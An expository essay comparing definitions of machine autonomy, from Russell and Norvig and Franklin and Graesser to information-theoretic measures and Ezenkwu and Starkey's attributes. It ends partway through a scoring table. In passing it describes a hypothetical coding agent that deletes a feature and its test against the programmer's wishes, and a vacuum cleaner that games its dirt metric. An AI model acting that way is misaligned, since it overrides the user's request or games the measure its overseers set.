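# What Makes a Machine Autonomous: Competing Definitions and Their Consequences for Safety and Regulation

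## What autonomy can mean in a machine

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). People described cities, regions and individuals as autonomous long before engineers described machines that way. Engineers, lawmakers and journalists now apply the word to vacuum cleaners, cars, weapons, space probes and programs that write other programs, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. An engineer may mean that nobody steers the machine, or that it learned its skill from experience. A philosopher may mean that it chooses its own goals, a definition that excludes vacuum cleaners.

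"Autonomous" is hard to define partly because it works like "independent". A country is independent of some other country in some respect, and calling a machine autonomous likewise says little without specifying from what and in what respect. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) therefore called autonomy a relational concept, and treated an agent's autonomy from the stimuli around it separately from its autonomy from other agents. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) defined an agent as autonomous from its environment or from another agent with respect to a particular goal and a particular resource it needs, and otherwise as dependent on them. By this definition, a delivery robot can be autonomous in finding its way through an office building but dependent on a person to open the doors.

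Three present-day systems show how much the answers can differ. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The passenger names a destination, the software drives, and the company offers the service only in places and conditions for which it has prepared the car.

A program can learn the board game Go by self-play, using games against itself instead of human games. Its designers supply the rules and a learning method, and it develops its skill at choosing moves through training.

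A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can continue or answer text it is given. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running code. A programmer describes a task, and the agent works through many steps before it reports back.

### Designer, operator and user

Whether a machine is independent of people depends on which people are meant. The designer decides what goes into the machine before it runs. The operator watches or steers it while it runs and can step in. The user wants the result. A hobbyist with a home-made robot fills all three roles, but with a robotaxi, the passenger is the user, the company's remote staff are the operators, and the designers are engineers who may have left years ago. With a coding agent, the programmer is often both user and operator, typing the request and approving the edits.

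Definitions of autonomy can differ in whose involvement they count. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a common definition in robotics, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, and adapts it to mean the extent to which an agent's design lets it run without *user* involvement. This change hardly matters for a coding agent, but it can affect how autonomous a robotaxi is judged to be, since the passenger may do nothing for the whole trip while remote staff help the car past a blocked lane. The user in this definition may also be another AI agent, so a coding agent that stops every minute for another program's approval would have low autonomy even if no human were involved.

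### Four kinds of independence

In most uses, "autonomy" means independence from one of four things: the operator's intervention, the designer's knowledge, goals set by someone else, or the limits of a defined scope. The literature has no settled names for these four senses, and most authors write "autonomy" for whichever one they mean.

Operator independence means that a system acts without human intervention while it runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "autonomy" in this sense, describing highly autonomous agents as deciding and executing on their own and agents with low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints. A coding agent's operator independence depends partly on its "harness", the software that runs the model's tools and keeps it gathering context, acting and observing the outcome in a loop. An engineer can increase the agent's operator independence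 by removing the approval step from the harness, without changing the model.

Autonomy can also depend on whether anyone has the authority to interrupt a machine, rather than on whether anyone does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only if no one retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. Under this definition, a car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is "delegated", however well it drives itself, and a robotaxi under its company's control would be too. Few people talk this way about cars, but the distinction matters for safety because a machine that has run uninterrupted for a long time poses a very different risk if it has no working stop button.

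A system has designer independence when its behaviour comes from its own experience rather than from knowledge its designer built in. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "autonomy" in this sense in their artificial intelligence textbook. The Go program is a good example, since it can play far better than the people who wrote it. A system can have designer independence without operator independence, or the reverse. A music box plays to the end without help but has learned nothing, while a robot arm may learn a grip by trial and error with a technician approving every attempt.

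Independence from given goals has a weaker and a stronger form. Solution autonomy is choosing the means to a goal that someone else has set. Goal autonomy is setting or changing one's own goals, including the final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls these weak and strong autonomy, and traces the strong form to Kant's idea that a moral agent gives itself the law. Some philosophers reserve "full autonomy" for a system that can change its final goal. The Go program has a great deal of solution autonomy because it finds moves nobody taught it, but it has no goal autonomy because it cannot choose a goal other than winning.

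How much solution autonomy an agent has depends on how the task was worded. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) distinguished closed delegation from open delegation. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects only its execution. In open delegation, the client names a result or an abstract action and leaves the plan to the agent. They argued that openness is often unavoidable because the client does not know enough about local conditions to specify everything. Openness also carries a risk, because the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the client expected.

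Falcone and Castelfranchi graded the kinds of help an agent can give, and their grades fit coding agents well. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass by editing one function. With literal help, the agent edits that function. With "overhelp", it also repairs a second function that has the same fault. With "critical help", it makes the test pass with a different edit from the one requested. With "hyper-critical help", the most extreme grade, it might judge the whole feature a security risk and delete it and its test, to serve an interest the programmer never mentioned. Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude agents that pursue their own goals, so on their account even the deletion is a form of help, though the programmer may disagree. Solution autonomy starts to resemble goal autonomy once an agent acts on its own view of what the client ought to want.

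Finally, defined scope is the set of tasks and conditions that a system is built for and that its makers claim it can handle. A robotaxi may need no driver in a mapped city in ordinary weather but be useless on a mountain track. The Go program's scope is a single game. Independence here means not depending on particular circumstances, and a machine would have it without limit only if it could handle any task under any conditions.

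### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine performs a task without human action by following a procedure fixed in advance. Almost everyone agrees that an ordinary toaster is automated. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) uses the example of a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time, whether or not the bread burns. On the view the paper describes, a machine becomes autonomous when it takes account of changes in its surroundings and acts on them, as a toaster would if it sensed the browning and stopped at the right shade.

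But the rule "stop when brown" is as fixed as the timer, and a designer wrote both. *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, defines autonomy differently. Automatic systems react to a simple threshold, automated ones follow elaborate rules written in advance, and autonomous ones find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to situations that nobody programmed step by step. Under this definition, the browning toaster is only automatic. The first account distinguishes autonomy from automation by responsiveness to the environment, while HIIG's does so by independence from the designer.

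Some authors draw no line of their own between automated and autonomous systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites work that distinguishes autonomous from automated AI by whether it learns. It also cites work on vehicles that treats "autonomous" as the highest of six levels of automation, at which the car needs no driver supervision. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules could reach that level, but it would not be autonomous under the learning criterion, even if it never had an accident.

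### What the early definitions of an agent assumed

The word "autonomous" became common in artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when researchers began to build what they called agents. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory contrasted these agents with older AI programs, which relied on a human operator to notice a problem, describe it in symbols the program could process, and carry out the program's answer. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate its sensor data to its motor commands so that it attends to those goals successfully.

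Maes's definition of autonomy combines operator independence with solution autonomy. It does not require learning, because she used a separate word, "adaptive", for agents that improve with experience. A vacuuming robot that never improves can still be autonomous in her sense.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with social ability, reactivity and taking the initiative. Autonomous agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. The words "or others" extend operator independence to cover intervention by other programs. The definition does not address where an agent's goals or knowledge came from, and Wooldridge and Jennings accepted a picture of an agent as a kind of software process running on its own.

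The most discussed definition comes from Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, who reviewed about a dozen existing ones and found no agreement. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1997) proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and it runs once and then waits for someone to run it again. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. Franklin and Graesser anticipated this result and accepted it, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes and that the class was probably too large to be useful without further conditions.

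Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" does not require goal autonomy. The agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that a designer put in. They even considered an agent whose single drive is to do whatever a man called George tells it. This agent still pursues its own agenda when it obeys George, though they conceded that it is a borderline case. The definition therefore requires only a weak form of operator independence and no designer independence. It also makes agency depend on circumstances, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a dark room.

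These definitions were all meant to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, not to decide which machines need watching. A low threshold was enough for that, but it is a poor guide to risk because it puts a thermostat in the same class as a coding agent with access to a company's servers.

### The objection that nothing is fully autonomous

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes a more radical complaint, that the phrase "autonomous system" describes nothing real. It first separates two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. NASA's engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers because a mistake would have been so costly, which left the rovers less self-directed than their abilities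 allowed. The opposite error is to let a machine run freely in a situation beyond its competence, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust.

Their objection is that self-sufficiency is always relative to a task and a situation. A thermostat can work unaided in a living room but not as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. No machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on his team, and the team depends on the wider mission. They conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, and that full autonomy in the usual simple sense is "barely possible". They support this by quoting the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which held in 2012 that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, and that humans supervise all machines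 to some degree.

The general point about competence is hard to dispute, but whether it rules out full autonomy depends on what "full" means. It rules out a machine with no limits of scope, but not a robotaxi that can finish a trip inside its service area without anyone stepping in. The Board's remark about supervision concerns operator independence. It is a factual claim about machines in use, and an operator could make it false by leaving a machine unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar factual claim, that fully autonomous AI agents are not *yet* in operation, and the "yet" implies that nothing rules them out in principle. The paper also separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, the degree to which it performs well. If that separation holds, an incompetent machine can still be autonomous, just as a bad driver whom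 nobody stops is acting quite independently.

The usual reply to the objection is that autonomy comes in degrees. No pump produces a perfect vacuum, yet engineers can say which of two chambers is emptier, and in the same way one machine can need less help than another. Goodrich and colleagues offer a way to count. Take all the courses of events that a robot's algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit; they call this set its behaviour potential, BP. Some of those courses pass through a goal state, and these make up its success potential, SP. The robot's "fulfilment" is the ratio of their sizes:

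fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A value of 1 means the robot always succeeds without help. Goodrich and colleagues' thermostat controls an air conditioner in a room with no heater, and its goal is to bring the room to or below a set temperature within 20 minutes. If the air conditioner is strong enough, the thermostat scores 1 because it succeeds from every starting temperature they allow, from −30 to 30 °C. They take this as an answer to the puzzle of the thermostat. In their account, it is autonomous because it needs no human input, but it can't do much because its behaviour potential is tiny.

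The ratio depends on both the machine and the task. If the same thermostat has to keep the room warm, it will fail from many starting points on a cold day, though nothing inside it has changed. In another example, a simulated robot crosses a 17-by-17 grid to reach the opposite corner. Its fulfilment is low when its moves go in the intended direction only 40% of the time and high when they do so 90% of the time. The comparison is not clean, because the robot with the more reliable moves also had a longer time limit and a plan that gave more weight to distant rewards. A high score also does not mean that anyone will let the machine run alone, as the Mars rovers show.

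Bradshaw and colleagues would add that a single scale from less to more autonomous is misleading, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time. Calling a machine "more autonomous" still makes sense if the speaker says in what respect. Suppose a robotaxi company halves the number of times its staff have to help its cars, and a year later opens the service in a city with snow. People might say both times that the cars have become more autonomous. The first change makes the cars more independent of operators, and the second widens their scope. Both changes could happen while the cars still go exactly where their passengers tell them to go.

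## The textbook definition: learning in place of the designer's knowledge

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system "autonomous to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They say in a footnote that "autonomous" had also come to mean something like not being under a human's immediate control, as in "autonomous land vehicle", and that their own sense is stronger.

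Their first example is a clock. Most clocks perceive nothing, so a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia keeps showing Californian time, and nobody considers this a fault. If the manufacturer had known about the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would behave perfectly, but Russell and Norvig write that "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer".

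Their second example is the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle carries on and makes the same plugging movements without it. The beetle's evolved behavior depends on the assumption that it still has the ball it picked up.

The textbook's third edition drops the clock from this discussion, keeps the beetle and adds the sphex wasp. The female wasp drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, then pulls the caterpillar in as food for her young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and according to the textbook she will do this dozens of times. Russell and Norvig rate her slightly above the beetle. She responds to the caterpillar's new position, whereas the beetle never notices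 its loss. But she cannot learn that her plan is failing.

### From experience to percepts

The definition's wording also changed. In the third edition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts" (what it senses at a given moment). Read literally, this makes a thermostat quite autonomous, since it responds to every temperature reading.

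Russell and Norvig must have meant that experience has to shape how an autonomous agent responds to its percepts, and that merely having percepts is not enough. In 1995 they considered an agent that looks up each action in a table with an entry for every possible history of percepts. For chess alone, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The agent would take account of everything it had ever perceived, yet they say it has "no autonomy at all", because the designer worked out every answer beforehand. A more recent version of the sentence, which someone copied into the online study notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, makes this requirement explicit by mentioning the agent's learning alongside its percepts.

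The two wordings also apply differently to an agent that has just been switched on and knows nothing. Both editions call such an agent completely autonomous and point out that it would have to act at random. That label fits the later wording fairly well, since the agent relies on nothing from its designer, but it fits the 1995 wording badly, since the agent has no experience to base its behaviour on.

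### Why a rational agent should learn

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that chooses the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in. Someone outside the agent sets this standard of success. By this definition, an agent with enough built-in knowledge could be rational without learning anything. Russell and Norvig accept this in the third edition of their textbook, where they write that if the designer knows the environment completely, the agent need not perceive or learn and "simply acts correctly".

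They object that such agents are fragile. A designer's knowledge is usually incomplete and partly wrong, and an agent that learns can make up for the gaps. A vacuum cleaner that learns where and when dirt tends to appear will do better than one that does not. This is why they say a rational agent *should* be autonomous, and why they described autonomy in 1995 as sound engineering practice.

The argument for learning is weaker the more the designer already knows. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the light never changes and the only choices are to accept a part or reject it. A designer might know everything relevant about that job, in which case the robot would gain nothing by learning.

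They also accept that an agent needs some knowledge at the start. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they can learn for themselves, and a designer can do the same for a machine. A household robot that began with no knowledge might fall down the stairs before it learned to avoid them.

Under this definition, the designer still has a good deal of influence. In the preface to the second edition, Russell and Norvig describe learning as "extending the reach of the designer into unknown environments". The designer typically chooses the performance measure as well, and the definition doesn't require the agent to question it. Their vacuum cleaner example shows what can go wrong. If the vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, it can do very well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. One that learns is more likely to discover this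 trick than one that follows a fixed route. It would have plenty of solution autonomy but lack the goal autonomy that Hooker and Kim require for full autonomy.

### How quickly built-in knowledge fades

According to the third edition, a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of its prior knowledge after enough experience. Russell and Norvig give no figures for how much experience this takes, but an invented example can show how the process works.

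Suppose a vacuum cleaner has to estimate how often the kitchen floor is dirty in the evening. Its designer guesses 90% of evenings and gives this guess the weight of *m* observations. The machine then makes *n* observations of its own. A standard Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, combines the two as a weighted average:

estimate = [m / (m + n)] × designer's guess + [n / (m + n)] × observed frequency

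The weight of the built-in guess is therefore *m*/(*m* + *n*). If *m* is 20 and the family eats out so often that the floor is dirty on only half the evenings, then after 20 evenings the guess has a weight of one half and the estimate is 70%. After 180 evenings the weight is one tenth and the estimate is 54%. The weight never reaches zero, but after a few years the guess makes no practical difference.

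The designer also decides how much experience the machine needs to outweigh the guess. If *m* were 2,000, the guess would still have about 92% of the weight after 180 evenings. Two machines with the same learning rule and experience can therefore differ greatly in autonomy, as Russell and Norvig define it, because they were given different values of *m*.

The formula also has a built-in assumption that does not fade with experience, which is that every evening is like every other. Suppose the family eats out every second evening, so that the floor alternates between dirty and clean. A person would notice this within a fortnight. The vacuum cleaner will not, because it keeps only a running average. Its estimate will settle near 50% and it will keep being wrong half the time, repeating its mistake like the wasp with her caterpillar. The weight m/(m + n) measures how much the designer's *guess*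 still matters, but not the influence of the designer's decision about what the machine can learn.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A better designer could give the vacuum cleaner a way to detect alternating evenings, weekly cycles or the effect of school holidays, but each of these would be more prior knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show that even a cleverer learning method could not do without such assumptions altogether.

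David Wolpert proved the version for learning in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares algorithms by their errors on cases that were not in their training data. Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, all algorithms have the same expected error when averaged over every possible relation between inputs and correct answers, equally weighted.

Wolpert and William Macready proved a matching result for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Here an algorithm looks for the best value of an unknown function by testing one point after another, with a finite number of points and possible values, and never tests the same point twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list *v* of values found in *k* tests,

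Σ P(v | f, k, a₁) = Σ P(v | f, k, a₂)

where P is the probability of finding that list and each sum runs over all possible functions *f*. An algorithm that does better than another on some functions must do worse on others, and over the whole set the differences cancel exactly.

The vacuum cleaner gives a small example of the learning version. Over four evenings there are 16 possible patterns of dirty and clean. One machine predicts that the fourth evening will match the majority of the first three, and another predicts the opposite. If the floor was dirty on the first three evenings, two patterns remain possible, one with a dirty fourth evening and one with a clean one, and each machine is right in one of them. The same is true after any other first three evenings, so each machine is right in 8 of the 16 patterns, which is no better than tossing a coin would do on average.

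The theorems imply that an agent treating every possible pattern as equally likely would do no better than chance in situations it had not met before, however much experience it had of others. Complete autonomy, in the sense of relying on nothing from the designer, would therefore be useless even to an experienced agent. This corrects one detail in Russell and Norvig's account. They say that an agent without built-in knowledge would have to act randomly while it has little or no experience, which suggests that experience will eventually solve the problem.

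The usual reply is that the theorems average over a collection of worlds, and in nearly all of them the past has no bearing on the future, so there is nothing to learn. The actual world is more regular. Floors get dirty when people cook, and people keep habits. In such a world, a learner with a few general assumptions, such as that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, can do well at many different tasks. This is enough to defend Russell and Norvig's claim that a truly autonomous agent should succeed in a wide variety of environments, as long as "a wide variety" does not mean all environments.

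But someone still has to build in even a general assumption, so autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense is a matter of degree. An agent has more of it when its designer supplied less, and less specific, knowledge about the task. "Most evenings are dirty" is specific to one kitchen, "evenings follow weekly cycles" would help in most homes, and "simple patterns are likelier" would help almost anywhere. Programs that learn games by self-play are a good test of how little a designer can supply. The definition's phrase "to the extent that" fits this reading, but the definition gives no unit for measuring the extent, and the fraction m/(m + n) works only when the designer has supplied a single guess.

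### Independence from the environment

A separate line of research does have a unit, the bit, but it measures something else. Its main source is *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008), published in a special issue of the journal *BioSystems*. In her introduction to the issue, *Autonomy: What is it?*, Boden (2008) called autonomy a buzzword and warned readers not to expect all the issue's clarifications to be consistent with one another.

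Bertschinger and colleagues ask how far a system determines its own next state, as opposed to having its surroundings determine it. They use mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the system's state, E the environment's state and *t* the time. In their simplest forms, the two measures are

A = I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sₜ | Eₜ)

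A* = I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sₜ)

A measures how much the system's present state helps predict its next state when the state of the environment is already known. It can also take into account more of the environment's history. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the environment affects the system but not the reverse. They recommend A*, which leaves out the environment, when the system fully controls its surroundings.

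Russell and Norvig's clock scores very high on both measures. If a clock has twelve hour positions and an observer does not know in advance which one it is at, A and A* both equal log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, because the present position fixes the next one exactly and nothing outside has any effect. No system with twelve states can score higher. A thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room is below 20 °C, and has no other memory, gets an A of zero, since anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more from the thermostat's present state. The clock scores high because it ignores its surroundings, which is also why the textbook uses it as an example of a machine *without* autonomy.

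The measures give different results when a system and its environment jointly determine what the system does next. For example, a lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and a child presses the button at random half the time. The lamp's next state can't be predicted from its present state alone or from the button alone, but the two together determine it. A* is then zero, while A is one bit. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives it as the standard case in which the result can't be credited to either the system or the environment alone. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure for systems whose inner workings are known. It resolves some other ambiguities about whether the system or its environment caused a correlation, but not this one.

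The deeper conflict with Russell and Norvig concerns memory. An agent's experience comes from its environment, so a measure that removes the environment's influence may also remove what the agent has learned. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, encountered this problem with small artificial networks that evolved in simulation to follow a path marked with turn symbols. The symbols' meaning stayed fixed in one version of the task but varied in two others, where the agents had to remember which symbol went with which turn. She calculated A using the agents' last four sensor readings as the environment's history. The agents that needed memory scored about 1 bit, and the others scored about 0.

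Albantakis suspects that this bit was a memory of something the agents had sensed earlier. It might have disappeared from the score with a longer history of sensor readings. She warns that with a long enough history, A may measure only random noise inside the system. If so, the most autonomous machine by this measure would be one that behaves erratically for no external reason. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because it frees a system from reacting to whatever it currently senses.

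*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measures to agents that learn by trial and error. One kind of agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which was sometimes hidden. The researchers varied the chance of hiding it from 0 to 1 in eleven steps and trained 30 agents at each step. A made up most of the information that agent and environment together gave about the agent's next memory state when the pattern was hidden more than half the time, and a small part when it was usually visible. The raw value of A fell as hiding increased, but the total fell faster, so autonomy rose only if it is measured as A's share of the total.

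Russell and Norvig's definition gives no reason to rank these agents in that order. They all had the same network design and training method, and each learned its behaviour from its own experience. This is as true of an agent that learned to copy what it saw as of one that learned to produce the pattern without seeing it. Under the textbook definition, an agent is even considered more autonomous when its behaviour depends *more* on what it perceives, whereas A rises when the agent can act without perceiving.

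### Learners that need constant help

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a machine that learns under supervision is more autonomous than one that runs alone but has learned nothing. A kitchen robot that is learning to load a dishwasher, with a person beside it all day to correct its grip and restart it when it gets stuck, therefore counts as more autonomous than a traffic light that has followed a fixed timetable for twenty years without anyone touching it. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition rules out direct intervention, so it would reverse this ranking.

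More help might make the robot more autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense. The robot receives the person's corrections through its sensors, so they are percepts, and each one it learns from replaces a little more of the knowledge its designer built in. In Bertschinger and colleagues' terms, the person is part of the robot's environment, and a robot would score zero on A if that person's commands alone determined its next state.

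The robot is autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense but not in the ordinary one, so their sense is not really "stronger", as they claim in a footnote. Their definition makes more sense as a way to decide whether good behaviour is due to the machine or to its designer, which is the question behind the clock example. The answer also gives some idea of how the machine will cope when its designer's assumptions turn out to be false, but not of whether the person in the kitchen can safely leave it unattended.

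The robot may need less help as it learns, and one day it may need none. Even then, its owner would have no timetable to consult, whereas the engineer who looks after the traffic light can read one and know what the light is meant to do at any minute next year.

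## The 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey: attributes of autonomy and research gaps

Russell and Norvig say that autonomy comes in degrees, but they give no checklist for assessing it. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019), two engineers at the University of Aberdeen, supplied one in *Machine Autonomy*. They reviewed earlier definitions, proposed their own and scored seven published systems against it, none of which got full marks.

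### A robot that knows everything in advance

Ezenkwu and Starkey write that, in the most popular view, an autonomous robot deals with its environment without "ongoing" human intervention. They first object to the word "ongoing", because it lets the designer do anything beforehand. An engineer could give a museum robot the floor plan, the position of every display case and a response to every blocked doorway, and the robot would count as autonomous if it then operated without help. They want to exclude such robots, for much the same reason that Russell and Norvig credited a clock's cleverness to its designer.

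Their second complaint is about how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "fully autonomous". NIST's 2008 terminology for unmanned systems, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, treats it as a mode of operation in which a machine carries out its assigned mission, "within a defined scope", without human intervention and while adapting to conditions. Ezenkwu and Starkey reply that a machine confined to a well-defined scope is not completely autonomous. They say the same about robots that perform surgery, drive on a highway or vacuum a floor, which another paper had called completely autonomous.

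They propose a different test, which involves moving the system to an unfamiliar domain and giving it suitable sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other parts that act on the world) without changing its algorithm. The system is autonomous if it learns to handle the new signals, adapts its behaviour and acts sensibly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner fitted with a camera and a hoe would have to learn to weed a garden.

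Ezenkwu and Starkey's disagreement with NIST is partly about terminology. NIST treats "fully autonomous" as one operating mode, alongside semi-autonomous operation, teleoperation and remote control, so the term describes how a machine is running on a particular mission. "Autonomous" alone is broader, because it covers missions that a machine completes "with or without" further interaction with people. NIST describes the scope of a machine's capability separately, along three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. A drone that needs no help over an empty field would rate high on independence and low on environmental complexity. Ezenkwu and Starkey want one term to cover all of this, as well as the designer's contribution.

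Their complaint applies more strongly to NIST's definition of adapting. An unmanned system adapts if it reacts, within its existing capabilities, to a change that prevents it from continuing its original mission. It may work out a new plan or just hover or stop until an operator instructs it, and it does not have to learn anything. A note in the appendix does distinguish a machine that only runs a preloaded sequence of actions, but the museum robot would still qualify if its engineer had programmed a few detours.

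The standards body SAE still bases its terminology for unmanned systems on NIST's ALFUS framework. SAE's *ARP6128A Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) is "stabilized", meaning SAE no longer plans to review it regularly.

### What every autonomous system must have

Ezenkwu and Starkey divide autonomy into nine attributes. They call five of them low-level, and a system that lacks any one of these is not autonomous at all:

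- Perception is the ability to extract useful features from sensor signals.
- Actuation is the ability to change the environment or the system's own internal state.
- Learning can take any of the usual forms, including learning from labelled examples, finding patterns in unlabelled data, and trial and error with rewards.
- Context-awareness is the ability to sense and interpret the current state of the surroundings and adapt to it.
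- Decision-making turns what the system perceives into a choice of action.

Most of the machines that the five attributes exclude are excluded because they do not learn, including thermostats and driverless cars that run entirely on hand-written rules. Context-awareness excludes little that the other four attributes do not, since Ezenkwu and Starkey say that a context-aware agent already has perception and learning.

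The threshold for calling a system autonomous is still fairly low. All seven systems that Ezenkwu and Starkey scored had the five attributes, including one that relied completely on experts to show it what to do. They therefore use "autonomous" for a large class of learning machines and "truly autonomous" for something nobody has built.

### The four attributes that set the degree

The remaining attributes, which they call high-level, are for ranking systems that passed the first stage. Domain-independence means the system needs no knowledge of its environment at design time and can cope with a new one without reprogramming. Self-motivation means it acts without a designer assigning values to particular situations or actions, and keeps learning out of something like curiosity.

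Self-recovery is the ability to analyse a failure and reorganise oneself to deal with it. Ezenkwu and Starkey have in mind robots that work where people, including repair technicians, cannot safely go. A system might foresee a failure and prevent it, recover afterwards, or fall back on simpler knowledge. For example, a robot whose map of a flooded tunnel has become useless could return to what it knows about how its wheels respond, and build a new map from there. Ezenkwu and Starkey add that the resulting behaviour may not be traceable to the robot's program. They do not present this as a concern, but it could make an accident harder to investigate.

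The last attribute, self-identification of goals, means developing the skills to achieve a goal that nobody has explicitly defined in the environment. Ezenkwu and Starkey illustrate the need for it with a self-driving car, because a programmer can hardly write down what safe driving means in every situation on the road.

### The obstacle the robot must push

Ezenkwu and Starkey illustrate the case for self-motivation with a robot that has to travel from point A to point B. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. The designer rewards it for avoiding obstacles and penalises it for hitting them. If an obstacle falls across the only route, the robot can reach B only by pushing it aside. The robot may not recognise this as the right action, because the reward function does not account for it.

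Whether the robot pushes depends on the reward for reaching B and the penalty for each bump, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching B and loses 4 for each bump. Reaching B with one push earns 6 points and waiting earns none, so a robot that knows pushing works will push. If it loses 20 points for a bump, pushing leaves it with −10, so it will wait forever.

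A robot can therefore fail because it never learned that obstacles move, or because it has learned this but its designer set the penalty for bumping them too high. Ezenkwu and Starkey mention a common remedy called an ε-greedy policy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.05 and there are four possible actions, the robot will bump the obstacle at random about once in 80 steps. The robot can learn from these bumps that the obstacle moves, but the penalty will still be too high, since each bump only confirms that bumping loses it 20 points.

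Curiosity might lead the robot to push the obstacle, but it might also lead the robot to push a vase or a toddler, which the penalty for bumping was presumably meant to prevent. The robot needs to understand why its designer disliked bumping and recognise when that reason does not apply. That is a matter of solution autonomy, since the goal of reaching B never changes.

### Curiosity as a reward

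Researchers usually build self-motivation into a machine as an *intrinsic* reward, one that the agent computes for itself instead of receiving it from the task. The curiosity-driven agent of Pathak and colleagues, which does best in Ezenkwu and Starkey's scoring, gets its reward from its own mistakes. Before each action it predicts what will follow, and afterwards it compares the prediction with the result. In simplified form,

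intrinsic reward = (size of the prediction error)²

An agent that has never jumped over a pipe will predict the result badly, so it will earn a large reward for trying. After a hundred jumps, it predicts the result well and the reward has almost disappeared, which gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere.

A well-known weakness of a simple version of this scheme is that an agent rewarded for every wrong prediction could watch television static indefinitely, because static is unpredictable. Pathak and colleagues therefore have the agent predict a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel. They train this description to keep what matters to the agent's own actions and ignore the rest.

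Self-motivation through an intrinsic reward makes an agent more independent of its designer, who no longer specifies what it should achieve in each environment. But the designer still sets the agent's final, more general goal by choosing the reward formula. An agent rewarded for surprise, for example, cannot decide to prefer comfort.

### Seven systems scored

Ezenkwu and Starkey scored their seven systems only on the four high-level attributes:

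| System | Domain-independence | Self-motivation | Self-recovery | Self-identification of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner for 3D navigation | no | no | no | no |
| Robot that learns to solve a spiral maze | no | no | no | no |
| Mobile robot with an evolved controller | no | no | no | no |
| Agent that learns Atari games | yes | no | no | no |
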